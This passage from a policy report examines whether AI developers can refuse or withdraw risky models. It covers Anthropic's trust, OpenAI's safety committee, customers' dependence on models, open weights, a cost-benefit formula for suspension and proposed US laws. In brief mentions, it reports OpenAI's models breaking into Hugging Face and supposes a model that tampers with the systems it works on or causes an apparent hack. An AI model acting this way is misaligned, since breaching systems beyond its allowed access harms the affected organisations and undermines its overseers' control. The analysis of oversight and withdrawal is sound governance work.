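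Outside shareholders face a far higher barrier to enforcing the trust agreement. They must have held at least 10% of the relevant voting shares for a year, and must keep that much until the case ends. With Anthropic valued at $1.5 trillion, that stake would cost at least tens of billions of dollars. The trustees, the company and the founders' group can also enforce the agreement, so in practice enforcement depends on the people the agreement is supposed to govern.

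Members of the public cannot sue over the balancing duty. Someone harmed by the model would have to bring an ordinary claim, such as negligence, and could do so only after the harm.

### What Anthropic told investors

In a passage that Lichtenberg quotes, Anthropic warned that Class A holders generally could not affect shareholder votes or elections of directors, "regardless of how they vote". It also told them that a team analyses whether each new model could assist cyberattackers, and that the company may delay a release, restrict access or withhold the model from general use based on the results.

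That warning is useful to anyone at Anthropic who wants to refuse a release. Investors often sue when a company's shares fall after bad news, claiming that the company hid a risk. They would struggle to make that claim about a safety delay, because Anthropic told them to expect one.

The filing is less encouraging about competition. By Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's central business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and it told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to do this. It was willing to accept outside evaluators inside the company even if its rivals did not, but thought that other measures to slow development had to cover the whole industry. Investors should therefore expect Anthropic to postpone a product occasionally, but it has not told them to expect it to fall behind on purpose.

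In the filing, Anthropic did discuss one safety measure that had caused trouble with customers, Fable 5's data retention. This gives investors a fairly concrete example of safety hurting sales.

### Pressure from contracts and share prices

Anthropic's funders and computing suppliers, as well as its shareholders, can make a delay expensive. Rijo found in the contracts filed with the prospectus that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets. Anthropic blacked out the targets, so outsiders cannot tell whether postponing one model could cause it to miss them. Google's shares carry no ordinary votes, but the ability to withhold money would still give it influence over Anthropic. Anthropic's computing commitments have a similar effect, because it must pay for them even if a new model is delayed.

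The founders also have their own money at stake. Each owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth almost $20 billion at the offering price. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave each with about $4 billion. A 5% fall in the share price would then cost each of them $200 million. Founders who have pledged this much are probably less tempted by money than most executives, but they almost certainly still care about the share price, which also affects what Anthropic can offer new staff.

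Sharma suggests that boards should plan for this pressure by working out, before they approve any launch, what a 90-day delay would cost. If the new model would have raised Anthropic's revenue by 5%, the invented figure used earlier for Astra and Fable 5, a 90-day delay would cost the company roughly $830 million at the third-quarter rate. That is less than 1% of what the offering raised, so Anthropic can afford to refuse a release at least once. It might not be able to afford repeated delays if customers began to leave.

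### Three objections to the structure

Investors' advocates have long disliked arrangements of this kind because they protect managers from shareholders. Anthropic has gone further than many companies. Because the trust elects most of the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from some governance rules. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee that nominates directors. If Anthropic's managers ran the business badly, public shareholders could do little except sell their shares.

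Anthropic's shareholders may be sacrificing less than it seems. Lichtenberg cites finance professor Jay Ritter's data on technology companies that have gone public in the United States since 1980. Those with more than one class of stock beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. Founders with an unusually promising business are in the best position to demand control, so the difference doesn't show that weak shareholders make companies better. But buyers of Anthropic's shares knew the terms and still paid more than the company had expected.

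The second objection is that a duty to benefit humanity is too vague to enforce. Experts told ABC News that Anthropic has wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said the real test will come when the public benefit "becomes costly". There is little precedent, because the other listed public benefit corporations, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are far smaller and none of them sells anything that could cause a catastrophe. The duty still gives a board that wants to refuse a release a good defence against shareholders, though it would do little to restrain a board that wanted to go ahead.

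That leaves a lot to the founders, and this is the most serious of the three objections. Anthropic presents the trust as helping to keep the company to its mission, but the founders run the company day to day, hold most of the general votes and can overrule the trust with their employees' help. The structure therefore protects the mission well against outsiders but rather poorly if the founders change their minds. That could happen without the founders becoming greedy. Kreps described Silicon Valley as a bubble where people "really think that what they're doing is for the good of humanity". A founder who sincerely believes that Anthropic must stay ahead of more careless rivals could approve a risky release and regard it as faithful to the mission.

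Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and its membership supports him, since none of the four trustees is best known for work on AI safety. They could hire advisers, and experience of running large institutions helps when confronting a chief executive. But trustees who depend on management to explain a technical danger would find it hard to spot one that management has missed. The trust is not known to have stopped a release, and management appears to have chosen the limits on Mythos Preview.

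### OpenAI's foundation and safety committee

OpenAI began as a non-profit, which later controlled a profit-making subsidiary. In October 2025 OpenAI turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, like Anthropic, and named it OpenAI Group. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares, while Microsoft held about 27%. The foundation kept the right to appoint and remove all of the company's directors, whereas Anthropic's trust elects only a majority.

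The attorneys general of Delaware and California could have challenged the change in court, and they obtained several conditions. On safety and security questions, OpenAI's directors must consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. This is stricter than Anthropic's duty to balance the two. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require further safeguards and halt a release, even one that OpenAI's other rules permit. Its chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, was not given a seat on the company's own board.

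Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI has, on paper, a named body that can stop a particular model's release. In the hypothetical dispute, the testers' concerns could go to Kolter's committee, which could order the two-month delay without replacing anybody. But the foundation is less separate from the company than this suggests. When the restructuring took effect, almost the same people sat on the boards of both, including Sam Altman, the chief executive whose decisions the foundation is supposed to check.

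There is no public record of the committee halting a release. Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that it could ask for delays until OpenAI had met certain conditions, but he declined to say whether it had ever done so, because its proceedings are confidential. OpenAI attributed the delay of GPT-6 Astra in 2026 to its safety framework and the aftermath of the Hugging Face breach, and the committee is not known to have ordered the delay. The committee may be effective because managers who know it could overrule them act cautiously, but outsiders could not distinguish this from a committee that approved everything.

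OpenAI's history also gives the best evidence of how much formal power matters in practice. In November 2023 the non-profit's board dismissed Altman, as it was entitled to do. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman was back within five days. The board had accused him of not being consistently candid and had not claimed that a model was unsafe, so the case does not directly show what happens when a board refuses a release. But it suggests that directors who confront a popular chief executive need the staff's support, and many employees at the time were expecting to sell shares at a high price. The same would probably be true at Anthropic, whatever its trust agreement allows.

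Google, Meta and xAI have no comparable outside body. Larry Page and Sergey Brin, Google's founders, hold just over half the votes in its parent company, and Mark Zuckerberg holds about 60% at Meta. xAI gave up its status as a public benefit corporation in 2024 and now belongs to SpaceX, which Elon Musk controls. These men could refuse a profitable release as easily as Anthropic's founders could, because their investors cannot outvote them either. However, they have no special legal duty to consider refusing, and nobody outside their companies chooses directors who might insist on it.

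## What makes a widely used AI product hard to withdraw

An AI developer that runs a model on its own servers can stop it everywhere within hours, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours in 2016, and Meta closed the public version of Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days in 2022. Physical products are harder to recall. A carmaker has to persuade owners to take cars with faulty brakes to a garage, and some never do, while a drug company has to get pills back from pharmacies and homes.

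O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) point out in *Deployment corrections* that nobody had come to depend on Tay or Galactica in the short time before they were withdrawn. They worried that companies would become less willing to withdraw models once a lot of other software relied on them. A shutdown can also be more disruptive because it is so quick. The owner of a recalled car can often keep driving until it is repaired, but a program that calls a withdrawn model fails at once.

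### Software built around one model

Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, searched public code on GitHub for changes that programmers made to replace models in routine retirements by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. An estimated 82% of the replacements came after the shutdown date, although the companies had announced most of the dates weeks or months ahead. Popular projects replaced their models as late as obscure ones did.

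Far fewer than 82% of the programs broke. About 40% of the late changes were repairs to a working product, and most of the others were planned updates or tidying up. But the study misses projects that failed and nobody fixed.

A typical program that only sent prompts to a model needed about six new lines of code to repair. Programs built on fine-tuned models, which customers had trained further for their own purposes, typically needed nearly 700, because that training does not carry over to a new model. Although most repairs were small, only 27% of the late fixes arrived within a month of the shutdown, so most of the delay probably came from people not noticing the problem or not getting round to it. Some programs hid the failure, including an app for identifying dog breeds that answered "Golden Retriever" every time after its model was shut down.

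A large business also has to test possible replacements for a withdrawn model. In *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*, Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026) describe how their employer, the software company Verint, replaced Claude 3 Haiku in a service that answers 5.3 million customer-support questions a month. Eleven models passed Verint's checks on cost, privacy and licensing. Two of them could not reliably produce the format the service needed, and others were too slow or not clearly as accurate as the old model. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most accurate, but it cost more than the old model and was not available in every region. Verint chose an open-weight Chinese model, Qwen3-32B, for most of the work.

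Verint's prompt for Claude worked well with the new models, so it tied the service to one supplier less than one might expect. Most of the work of switching was checking the answers. Verint has more than a dozen products that use language models and has to replace each model about once a year. It can manage this with some warning, but if a model were withdrawn suddenly, it would have to choose between an untested model and no service.

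### What businesses expect to lose

The IBM Institute for Business Value's *The calculus of AI sovereignty* reports a survey of 1,000 executives in 16 countries from February to April 2026, according to IDM's *AI Vendor Lock-In Now a Business Continuity Risk*. Of those executives, 71% said switching their main AI supplier or model would be difficult, and 81% said a seven-day outage at that supplier would do severe or critical harm. In a similar survey of 500 American executives, described in Zapier's *Nearly 3 in 4 enterprises say losing AI vendors would disrupt core*, only 6% could stop using their main supplier without interruption, and 27% relied on it for most or all of their operations.

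These figures probably exaggerate the effect of a typical withdrawal. IBM and Zapier sell products meant to make switching easier, so they benefit when companies worry about losing a supplier. Both asked about losing a whole supplier, but a developer that suspends one model usually keeps the others running. Only 9% of the executives in IBM's survey claimed an excellent understanding of what their company depended on, so many of the 81% were guessing.

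Zapier's questions about experience of switching are more useful. Of those surveyed, 89% thought they could switch suppliers within four weeks. But of the two-thirds who had tried to move between AI platforms, 58% said the move had failed or had taken much more effort than expected. Companies may therefore be overconfident about switching, even if they exaggerate how much an outage would harm them.

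Many large companies already use several AI suppliers, but this often doesn't protect them against a product's withdrawal. According to a16z's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, a survey by an investment firm, 81% were using or testing at least three families of models, up from 68% less than a year earlier. IBM found that companies mostly ended up with several suppliers because departments had chosen separately or local rules required it, and that deliberately reducing risk was the least important reason. A company that uses one supplier's model for customer service and another's for programming has no replacement ready for either.

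### Contracts, habits and competitors

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, and Anthropic promises at least 60 days, as Kim notes. These notice periods suit routine retirements but not emergencies. Some service contracts also guarantee minimum uptime or set deadlines for fixing faults. O'Brien and colleagues warn that such terms could push a developer to restore a dangerous model too soon, and recommend writing exceptions into the contract beforehand.

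Habit also keeps old models in use. People who were fond of GPT-4o protested its retirement, but businesses can be slow to switch even without this attachment. In a16z's survey, many OpenAI customers still used earlier models because they had adopted them first and the models worked "well enough". Such a customer gains little from an upgrade and has to pay for the testing.

Developers may fear losing customers to rivals more than they need to. Among the replacements in Kim's study that named a new model, only about 8% switched to another company's model, and customers whose programs had broken were no more likely to leave than other customers. But in those cases the developer usually had a newer model to offer. A company that suspends its best model can offer only an older one, and a rival may have something better. The incentive that worried O'Brien and colleagues would then apply, because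 the cautious company would lose customers to a less cautious one.

AI developers also depend on their own models to write code. They can usually withdraw a product from customers and keep using it themselves, just as Anthropic's staff used models the company had not released. But if the model is unsafe for staff too, for example because it tampers with the systems it works on, the company would lose a tool its engineers rely on just when they have to find and repair the fault. Customers could have the same problem. In Kim's study, 43% of the code changes were labelled as written with help from an AI coding assistant, so withdrawing a popular coding model might slow the repair of the programs it had broken.

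### Collingridge's dilemma

Most of these obstacles grow with time. David Collingridge, who studied technology policy at Aston University, described the general problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. People can easily change a new technology, but they do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, they have built so much around it that changing it is slow and expensive.

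One objection is that people often do foresee the harm. Older undressing apps had already shown how people might misuse Grok's image editor, so ignorance was not the main obstacle, and waiting for more evidence would not have helped. Sometimes the people who profit from a technology already know enough about the harm, but others lack the power to make them act.

The second half of the dilemma is also too pessimistic as a general rule. Governments removed lead from petrol long after most of the world's cars had come to use it. The phase-out took decades, but it succeeded because refiners had other ways to make suitable fuel and the law applied to every refiner. How hard a technology is to withdraw therefore depends on the available substitutes as well as its age.

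Collingridge's account also fits products that are finished before release better than ones that keep changing afterwards. A staged release lets a developer change a hosted model before many people depend on it. This eases the dilemma but doesn't remove it, since some harms appear only after months or among very large numbers of users.

Collingridge still saw some hope of control. He thought that people deciding in ignorance should prefer options that are easy to reverse and keep watching for signs of error. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, found that later writers cite the dilemma much more often than they engage with his work in depth. His advice deserves more attention because it is more useful to an AI developer than the dilemma is. A company can decide how hard a new model will be to withdraw, even though it can't know all the model's faults.

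### Why nobody can recall open weights

Publishing a model's weights is the least reversible way to release it. In April 2024 researchers at Microsoft's Asian laboratory published the language model WizardLM-2. Microsoft removed it within hours because the team had "accidentally missed" a required safety test. According to Slashdot's *Microsoft takes down AI model published by Beijing-based researchers*, the Deployment Safety Board was supposed to approve each model before publication, after testing whether it would, for example, create violent content.

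By the time Microsoft withdrew WizardLM-2, several people had downloaded the files, and copies were soon all over the internet, as 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reported. OctoAI's *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B* shows that commercial use also continued after the withdrawal. OctoAI, which ran open models for paying customers, tested the model's toxicity itself and kept offering it under the name "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned", which a customer who had heard about the withdrawal might not have recognised.

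The episode is evidence about recalls but not about harm, because Microsoft had missed a test and had not found a danger. The model was also public for only a few hours. If a developer discovered a fault after a year, far more copies would be in circulation.

Google faced a milder version of the problem in November 2025, when it removed Gemma, its family of open-weight models, from AI Studio, a website for trying its models. Senator Marsha Blackburn had complained that Gemma invented a criminal allegation against her. Anyone who had already downloaded the model files could keep using them.

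Some businesses choose open-weight models because the developer cannot switch off a copy they run themselves. IBM recommends open models partly because they leave a customer less dependent on any one supplier. However, the developer also cannot switch off a copy run by a criminal.

### When a suspension is worth its cost

For a hosted model, one can compare the costs and benefits of a suspension day by day. The benefit is the expected harm that it prevents. The costs are the developer's lost revenue and the customers' losses, after subtracting the fees they no longer pay. A suspension pays if

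H × (1 − r) > R + C

where H is the expected daily harm from leaving the model on, r is the share of that harm that would happen anyway, R is the daily lost revenue and C is the customers' daily loss.

A hypothetical model has a 0.1% chance each day of enabling an attack that would cost $20 billion, so its expected harm is $20 million a day. The model earns $10 million a day and is worth another $30 million a day to its customers. If they have no alternative, suspending it would cost $40 million a day, twice the expected harm it would prevent.

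Now give the developer an older model as a fallback. It provides 80% of the value and carries 10% of the danger.

| Millions of dollars a day | No fallback | Older model available |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm prevented | 20 | 18 |
| Developer's lost revenue | 10 | 2 |
| Customers' losses | 30 | 6 |
| Net benefit of suspending | −20 | +10 |

The fallback makes the suspension worthwhile although the danger is the same. It lowers the chance of an attack above which a suspension is worthwhile from one in 500 a day to about one in 2,250, so the company can act on weaker evidence. This matters because nobody can estimate such chances precisely, and early evidence of a fault is usually weak.

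Suspending the model would have less benefit if attackers moved to a competitor's model, as they may. If half the harm that the suspension would otherwise prevent still occurred this way, the net benefit would fall from $10 million a day to $1 million. Customers may also have to repair their software before the fallback works. If the repairs cost them $100 million in total, a suspension with a net benefit of $10 million a day would have to last more than ten days to be worthwhile. A developer can avoid much of that cost by automatically redirecting requests to the older model, at least for programs that don't need the newer one's special features.

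The developer's own calculation is different because the developer does not bear most of the harm. With the fallback, suspending the model costs the developer $2 million a day. If it expected to pay for only 5% of any damage, suspending would save it $0.9 million a day, so it would lose money by doing what is best for everyone. It would have to bear about 11% of the damage before its interests matched the public's. A good fallback therefore narrows the gap between private and public interests but may not close it.

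### Preparing to withdraw a model

O'Brien and colleagues, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, describe how a developer could prepare to withdraw a model. It could limit who uses the model, how often, with which features or for what purposes, and reserve a complete shutdown for the worst cases. It would decide in advance what evidence triggers each step. Customers such as hospitals and power companies could keep their access while everyone else lost it, or switch to an older model, ordinary software or human staff. The developer would also settle refunds beforehand so that the cost did not surprise it during an emergency.

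They also ask who should have the authority to stop a model. Toyota let any worker on a production line halt it by pulling a cord. In one of their invented scenarios, a security team notices that a model is giving many customers answers unrelated to their requests. The team concludes that there has been a hack and shuts the model down while the chief executive is asleep. It later discovers that the model itself was responsible. A company that gave staff this power would have to accept some false alarms, but the decision would not rest entirely with the people most responsible for revenue.

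An older model is a good fallback only if it doesn't have the same fault. In that scenario, the company also keeps its earlier models switched off until it has checked them. The older model must be ready to run, too. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of retired models, according to Kim, but running one as a service would also take up-to-date safeguards and enough chips. Suspending the newer model would free many of the chips.

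Longer notice seems to help with routine retirements. In Kim's study, 89% of the replacements of Anthropic's models came after the shutdown, compared with 13% for OpenAI's Assistants API, which closed with a year's notice. Kim's estimates imply that doubling the notice period cuts the odds of a late replacement by roughly 60%. That figure is uncertain because it depends heavily on the Assistants API. Customers had to write substantially new code to replace that service, so they had more reason to plan ahead. For one early OpenAI model, 97% of replacements were late despite six months' notice. A long notice period also keeps a flawed model in use, so it suits models that are being retired only because they are old.

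IBM and Zapier recommend putting a layer of software between a company's programs and its AI models, so that staff can change the model in one place. In Kim's data, however, 70% of replacements were late among projects that already had such a layer, compared with 72% among those without one. The layer can make switching easier, but someone still has to notice that a switch is necessary. Developers could force customers to notice by switching off an old model for an hour or two on announced dates before its retirement, which would also show whether customers' fallbacks work.

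Developers that prepare for a withdrawal still fear losing customers to rivals. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that developers could pool money to compensate a member that has to withdraw a model, as shipowners do for large claims. This would reduce what a developer loses by being cautious, but the members would have to agree on which withdrawals to compensate, and a company might take more risks if others shared the cost.

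### Powers to order a withdrawal

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to make a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model under the AI Act. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission is not known to have ordered a withdrawal so far. Its slow case against X suggests that it might struggle to act within hours, although that case falls under a different law.

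The United States has no law written to let officials order the withdrawal of an AI model, so the government used export controls against Fable 5. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus on requiring developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. Such rules may lead a company to withdraw a model, but they don't let an official order it to.

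Several proposals in Congress would go further, though none is law. A House bill introduced after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face would let the government shut down or restrict risky models, according to *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). In September, senators were negotiating a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

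By December there were three more detailed proposals, none of which would override stronger state laws. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). The MONITOR Act would require approval before any advanced model was released. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for some of the harm their models cause, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three.

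Developers are trying to influence these laws. A draft bill that Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers leaked in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the draft was weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder. The following month Amodei publicly proposed letting the government block risky training.

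A regulator that blocks a release causes little disruption, because nobody depends on the model yet, but it has to rely on tests and forecasts. If it waits and orders a withdrawal later, it can use evidence from real customers, but by then a shutdown would hurt them. A sensible law would probably include both powers and let essential services keep limited access during a shutdown. For open weights, only the power to block a release is of much use, because once people have downloaded the files, a regulator can punish the developer but cannot get the model back.
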